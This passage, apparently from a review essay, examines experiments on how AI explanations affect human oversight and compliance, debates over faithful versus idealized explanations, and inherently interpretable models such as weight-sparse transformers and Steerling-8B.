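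Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This is different from faithfulness, because a text can describe an X-ray accurately without describing how the AI reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four combinations:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | The reader may notice the AI's error | The reader may accept the AI's error |
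| AI is right | The reader may reject good advice | The reader may accept good advice |

Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to average accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers grouped the cases by whether the AI and the explanation were each right. When both were right or both were wrong, people who saw text and a heatmap together were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. When only one was right, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

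Written explanations alone made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, people were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap. When the AI was wrong but the text was largely correct, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. Participants still liked text best, and they thought the AI was less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same. Many of these differences only just reached statistical significance, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

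A faithful explanation can help an overseer catch a wrong answer by showing that the AI relied on poor evidence. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia because of a mark on the edge of the image, a heatmap that highlights the mark gives the doctor a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. An explanation that always points to sensible evidence removes this warning. But a heatmap can also highlight the wrong place because the explanation method is inaccurate, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results how often each happened.

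### Correct advice with incorrect reasons

Incorrect explanations might also do harm later, when people have to work without the AI. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve with some form of help, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but one group saw explanations that described features of the wrong style, while still referring to things visible in the picture.

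Afterward, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterward | Change from first test (points) | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
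| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's later unaided work. The group given correct explanations finished 9 points ahead of the group given incorrect ones, but this gap could be chance ($p=0.085$), and the first group was already almost 7 points ahead before anyone saw an explanation. Both groups improved, by 13.7 points with correct explanations and 11.2 with incorrect ones.

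There is better evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's understanding of the styles. Descriptions by people who saw incorrect explanations scored lower than those by people who saw only the AI's answers ($p=0.046$), though they did not differ significantly from those by people who saw correct explanations. While the AI was available, people with incorrect explanations were less accurate than people with correct ones, but about as accurate as people who saw only answers. They could open correct descriptions of the three styles at any time during this part, which may have limited the harm.

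### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decide which of 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity competition should advance to the next round. The evaluators worked without AI help, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale.

Evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who had no AI help. On objective criteria, which concern facts, the rationales made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's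 rationales were plausible justifications and did not show how the model had reached its recommendations.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on 3,002 decisions. Evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who worked alone. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject entries, including entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales were better than no help, but in all of them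 adding rationales increased compliance without improving decisions.

### When omissions do harm

These experiments suggest that an inaccurate explanation is most dangerous when the missing or distorted part is relevant to the decision, the overseer cannot check it independently, and the format gives no sign that anything is missing.

The bail study provides the best evidence that the effect of an error depends on its relevance to the overseer's decision. All three explanations misrepresented the model to some extent, and even the one that included race and gender got about 1% of the predictions wrong. That error made no apparent difference to the students' decisions, but leaving out race and gender reversed most of them.

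The MIT Solve results fit the idea that independent checks protect people. An evaluator can look up whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but not whether a project is promising. Expertise can also be a check. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. Expertise didn't give the MIT Solve experts this advantage, perhaps because they were judging a matter of taste, which knowledge of a field doesn't settle.

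People also have to find the check worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which examining an AI's summary and explanation of a passage was as hard as doing the reading task without help, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without looking closely. A simple explanation that omits some detail can therefore still improve oversight if it makes errors easier to find.

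An auditor who tests only the factors an explanation mentions can't find the ones it omits. If none of a lender's explanations mentions race, for example, the auditor never tests race. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that report which factors influenced their answers, and recommends checking some factors regardless of what the model reports. This removes the incentive to leave factors out, without increasing the total number of checks. If an auditor tests each unmentioned factor in a random 10% of decisions, the chance of never testing race in 30 decisions is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

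The evidence on whether noting omissions helps is less direct, because none of these experiments compared the same explanation with and without a note about what it left out. The law students received a general warning about correlation, but most of those who saw no mention of race still trusted the model. A specific note that the model uses race would probably have worked better, since students who saw race in the rules nearly always rejected the model.

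Explanations can also mislead without omitting anything the reader needs to know about the model. In the X-ray study, an accurate description of the image could persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. The rationales at MIT Solve also served as arguments for a recommendation. Only the bail study tested a readable surrogate, so the evidence from these experiments that readability constraints themselves mislead overseers is narrower than the evidence that persuasive text does.

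### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers argue that an inaccuracy in an explanation is not always a fault. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares explanations of AI models to idealized models in science, which deliberately misrepresent things but still help people understand them. He is answering the objection that a surrogate works completely differently from the model it explains, and so only rationalizes the model's decisions.

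The ideal gas law is a familiar example of an idealization:

$$PV=nRT$$

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to the amount of gas $n$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet for air at room temperature and ordinary pressure the law is accurate to well within 1%. We also learn from the simplification that the size of the molecules hardly matters under these conditions. In the same way, an overseer could correctly learn from a list of five factors that the other hundred hardly matter for a decision.

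Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and they have more accurate equations for those conditions. An overseer who relies on a surrogate to explain an AI model often has only an average fidelity score, which doesn't show where the surrogate fails. The person who chooses the simplification may also gain from it. For example, a lender might prefer an explanation that leaves out race for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding.

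Sullivan (2024) accepts in *SIDEs* that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still be acceptable. She proposes a framework for deciding whether an explanation's distortions make it a successful idealization or a deception. She finds that leading methods for scoring features can fail as idealizations, as can methods that show how a different input would have changed a decision, and she suggests remedies.

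An evaluation of an explanation with a readability constraint has to establish what the explanation is for, whether it is accurate about what matters for that purpose, and whether its readers know where it is inaccurate. The explanation of the bail model that left out race was inaccurate about something that matters for deciding whether to deploy the model, and the students who read it had no way to tell.

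### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, rejects the use of explanations of black box models for important decisions. She argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a complex model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She also argues that if an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't trust either it or the model it explains. She recommends using a model that people can read in the first place.

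Rudin points out that an explanation can make a model look worse than it is. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They fitted a linear formula to its scores and found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS's scores may not depend linearly on age. A linear formula would then get the effect of age wrong, and race could make up for part of the error because it is correlated with age. The formula could therefore depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

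Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions about individuals. If explanations are accurate for nine in ten applicants, a refused applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of the accurate ones, and an error may deny them a loan or their freedom. The argument is weaker when someone wants a rough description of many decisions, such as whether a lender's model relies more on income or on debts. They can still learn this from an explanation that is wrong about some applicants.

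The idealization defence is only a partial answer to her argument. It shows that a false explanation can be useful, but not that people who rely on an explanation can tell whether theirs is useful.

### Plausibility as a goal

Developers could try to win people's confidence by making explanations more convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 181 papers that introduced explainable AI (XAI) methods and evaluated them quantitatively. Of these, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, typically measuring how closely the explanation matched reasons that people had marked.

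*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against this practice partly with a theorem about people who decide whether to accept an AI's answers. Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy, $H$ the person's accuracy when working alone, and $a$ the share of answers that the person accepts. If acceptance has nothing to do with who is right, then

$$\text{joint accuracy}=aA+(1-a)H\;\le\;\max(A,H)$$

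because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, accepting 60% of the answers gives a joint accuracy of 76%. Using the AI alone would be better.

The person and the AI can do better together only if the person is more likely to accept correct answers. Suppose the person accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that the two make mistakes independently. Their joint accuracy is then

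$$0.8\,(0.9+0.1\times0.7)+0.2\times0.6\times0.7=0.86$$

which is higher than either achieves alone. Explanations can help with this if they are more convincing for correct answers than for wrong ones. Making all of them more convincing increases the number of wrong answers that people accept. The X-ray results show the same pattern, since explanations helped when their correctness matched the AI's.

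An implausible explanation can also be informative. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes bees by the flowers around them. People wouldn't define a bee by its flower, but they can use an explanation that highlights the flower to understand how the classifier works and when it is likely to fail. A method optimized to match human reasons would highlight the bee instead.

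This is a particular problem for readability constraints that build in people's expectations. A surrogate that is only allowed to show risk rising with debt will never show it falling, even if the model predicts lower risk at higher debt. The result looks sensible for good and bad models alike, so an overseer cannot judge from its plausibility which direction the effect takes in the model. The paper still accepts plausibility as an intermediate measure if developers check that it is associated with something useful, such as correct answers or the detection of bias.

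### Testing a monotone curve and a short list

In the example of the four debt levels, the model gives applicants with no debt a risk of 0.30, but the best rising curve gives them 0.20. The lender refuses anyone above 0.25, so it refuses these applicants even though the curve puts them below the cutoff.

The curve works as an idealization if its purpose is to tell people with high debt whether medium debt would be enough to get a loan. It correctly shows the risk falling from 0.40 to 0.20, and its inaccuracy about people with no debt doesn't matter for that question. But an applicant who reads the same curve and pays off everything will be refused. The curve would also mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the lender turns away people with no borrowing history. A note that the model assigns a risk of 0.30 to people without debt would prevent both mistakes without making the rest of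 the curve harder to read.

Suppose the spam filter's explanation lists only the two strongest words and correctly gives their contributions as 1.0 each. If the filter blocks scores above 5, deleting either word is enough to get the email through. The explanation omits eighteen words that add 0.2 each, but this doesn't affect the choice of which word to delete.

If the filter blocks scores above 1.5, the same list is just as accurate but misleads the sender, because deleting both words still leaves a score of 3.6. Printing the limit and the total score of the omitted words next to the list would show the sender that those words are enough to block the email by themselves.

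That total wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the filter penalizes foreign surnames. One of the eighteen words could be a surname, and the auditor couldn't see its 0.2 in the 3.6. The auditor would have to change the surname and run the filter again.

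## Building the constraint into the model instead of the explanation

The rising curve for four levels of debt would be right about every applicant if the lender used the curve itself to make decisions. Building the constraint into the model this way keeps the explanation faithful, but it makes the model less accurate or increases the computation required. Koklev's monotone credit models lost at most 2.9% of their AUC to the constraint.

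### Deploying the approximate model

Zhang and colleagues suggest the same exchange for image classifiers. The approximate model they would deploy drops the remainder's contribution from each class score, so the concepts account for the whole score. With 30 or more concepts, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points from the original networks' scores of about 76% on everyday photographs and 84% on bird photographs.

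The accuracy loss was similar for NMF and PCA, but people found PCA's concepts much harder to recognize, which shows that a description can be exact without being readable.

The test was also easier than normal use. Zhang and colleagues fitted separate concepts for each class and let the approximate model choose among only five candidate classes per photograph. If the original network has to supply those candidates, the system still depends on it. A model covering all 1,000 classes, with 30 concepts for each, would also have 30,000 concepts.

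The description is exact only for the last step, because the network's earlier layers compute the concept amounts. If the network detects a dog's ear in a photograph of a cushion, the explanation correctly includes a large amount of "ear" but doesn't show how the network arrived at that amount.

### Rewarding a model for being easy to explain

Developers can also leave the model's form unrestricted and penalize it during training for being hard to explain. In 2020, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced a method called ExpO that minimizes

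$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(f,x_i,y_i)+\lambda R(f,x_i)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the usual prediction error, and $R$ measures how poorly a linear formula fits the model near the input $x_i$. To calculate $R$, ExpO samples $m$ points $x'_j$ around the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula with coefficients $\beta$ to the outputs. The penalty is the formula's average squared error:

$$R(f,x_i)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\mathsf T}x'_j\big)^2$$

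A larger $\lambda$ pushes the model harder toward nearly linear local behavior. The method needs more sampled points than features, since otherwise the formula could fit every point perfectly. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

On seven datasets, ExpO reduced the squared error of LIME's explanations by 28% to 97%. The models' own prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the others. For one house in a housing dataset, LIME's explanation of the ordinary model had 11 nonzero coefficients after rounding, while its explanation of a model trained with the version of ExpO that needs less computation had seven.

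The explanations were still not exact. On the housing data, their squared error fell from 0.140 to 0.057. House prices were scaled to a variance of 1, so the formula differed from the model's output by about a quarter of a standard deviation. ExpO encourages a format without enforcing it, so analysts still have to measure fidelity.

Plumb and colleagues also asked people to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time and getting a new explanation after each change. The 54 people in the analysis averaged 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 found the ordinary model's more useful, and 15 had no preference. Everyone had explanations for both models, so some of the improvement may have come from a smoother model being easier to control by trial and error.

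A model trained to suit one format of explanation may be hard to explain in another. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees poorly, although people can read such trees directly.

### Removing weights from an ordinary network

Another approach is to give the network fewer connections. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ten classes and removed its smallest weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values, trained the network again, and repeated the process until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout.

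CRAFT extracted concepts for the class "parachute". With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, the main concepts still showed parachutes and brightly colored canopies. From 30%, concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and other textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant.

These results are better evidence that heavy pruning harms concepts than that light pruning improves them. The clearest gains from light pruning were in heatmaps, which became more concentrated on a few pixels. The researchers also judged the concepts by eye and for only one class. Unlike the concepts, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients benefited from heavy pruning and were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weights removed. An analyst could not have told from accuracy or heatmap faithfulness that the concepts were becoming harder to recognize.

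Suwal and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning forces different visual patterns to share the same activations. If so, adding neurons might make a network with few connections more readable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built language models of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They let all weights be nonzero at the start and gradually reduced the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

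Widening these models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave concepts more room to have their own neurons. The wider models predicted text better and were easier to interpret.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

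The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. The kind can be read from the sign of another neuron, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

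Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good score on the original task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen.

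The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. A circuit is also still an approximation, because it replaces everything outside it with averages, even though the model itself obeys the format exactly.

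Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, so their method can't produce a readable version of the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

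Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed which mark the ordinary model predicted. This approach avoids deploying the compute-intensive sparse model, but it makes that model a surrogate again, so someone has to test its faithfulness to the ordinary model.

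### Can people understand single weights?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights have simple descriptions. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark".

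Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1-0.1$, so it is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. The limit on tokens is there because a rule that covered everything would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

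| Model | Weights whose rule passed on the original text | Weights whose rule passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity made individual weights easier to describe. Yet at least 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from each sparse model had no reliable short rule. Among weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter had one. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so a reader would still need to find out what it does.

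### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs added a readable layer to a language model instead of making its weights sparse. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output layer, it splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

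Each concept has a direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and an amount between 0 and 1. An automatic system labeled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, and the model learned about three times as many unnamed ones. The output layer is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from these concepts and the remainder. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token.

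Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement requires the attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input or a concept. Validity requires the change to be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Blacking out part of a photograph often fails this condition. Steerling was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its importance produces the kind of input it was trained on.

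The word attributions that Madsen and colleagues display are less reliable because they come from Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the mask to the real word. The model was trained on masks and words, but not on the mixtures between them.

Concepts can fail the validity condition too. After the first stage of training, the researchers tried to make the model write about chosen concepts by adding the concepts' directions to its activations. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, because the model had never encountered such additions in training. After the researchers trained the model on these additions, its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

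### Steerling's performance

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of ordinary models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions. The scores in the two columns come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
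| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored 6 points below the average of the other six, and the instruction-trained model scored 12 points below the average of its five competitors. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so they are not a demanding standard in late 2026. But they took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train, which could explain some or all of the gap.

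Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. One reason to expect this is that the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling. The conclusion is plausible for the sizes they tested, though they fitted each trend to only four levels of computing power. Training a version of Steerling without the concept layer on the same data would directly measure this reduction at 8 billion parameters.

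### How much does the exact sum explain?

Steerling's sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts do not reproduce. Random concept directions would also give an exact sum, just as error nodes make an attribution graph match its model. The quality of the explanation depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concept names are accurate.

Named and unnamed concepts together supplied 87.6% of the contributions to the base model's predictions, by Madsen and colleagues' measure. If named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would give 87.5%, although named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total.

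The researchers kept the remainder, which also contributes to accuracy. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing it raised the concepts' share to 100% but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

Named concepts can also carry information that their names don't cover, as in the soft concept bottlenecks. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the output would be numerically correct, but someone checking the model for gender bias would see only "sports".

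To limit this leakage, the researchers replaced some predicted concept amounts with the automatic labels during training. They phased out these replacements before training ended because the finished model has to work without labels. They checked the names by asking people how well each one fitted a list of characteristic words. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This supports the choice of names, but a name can fit those words even if the model's concept also encodes gender.

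The sum also covers only the end of the network. It can show that "sports" raised the score of the word "team", but not how the earlier layers determined that "sports" was present.

Even a complete and correctly labeled sum would be too long to read. At 160 concepts per token, an answer of 200 tokens could have 32,000 contributions. Weight-sparse models have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues expect extremely large circuits for complex behavior. The general reason is Suzuki and Wang's inequality, which implies that a model that does well on a complex task can't have a short, completely faithful explanation.

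People will see a shortened list, such as the five concepts with the largest contributions. But because the model itself is built to use the format, software can calculate the exact total contribution of the omitted concepts for every answer. An analyst using a surrogate would have to run the original model to find out how far the explanation is from that model's output.
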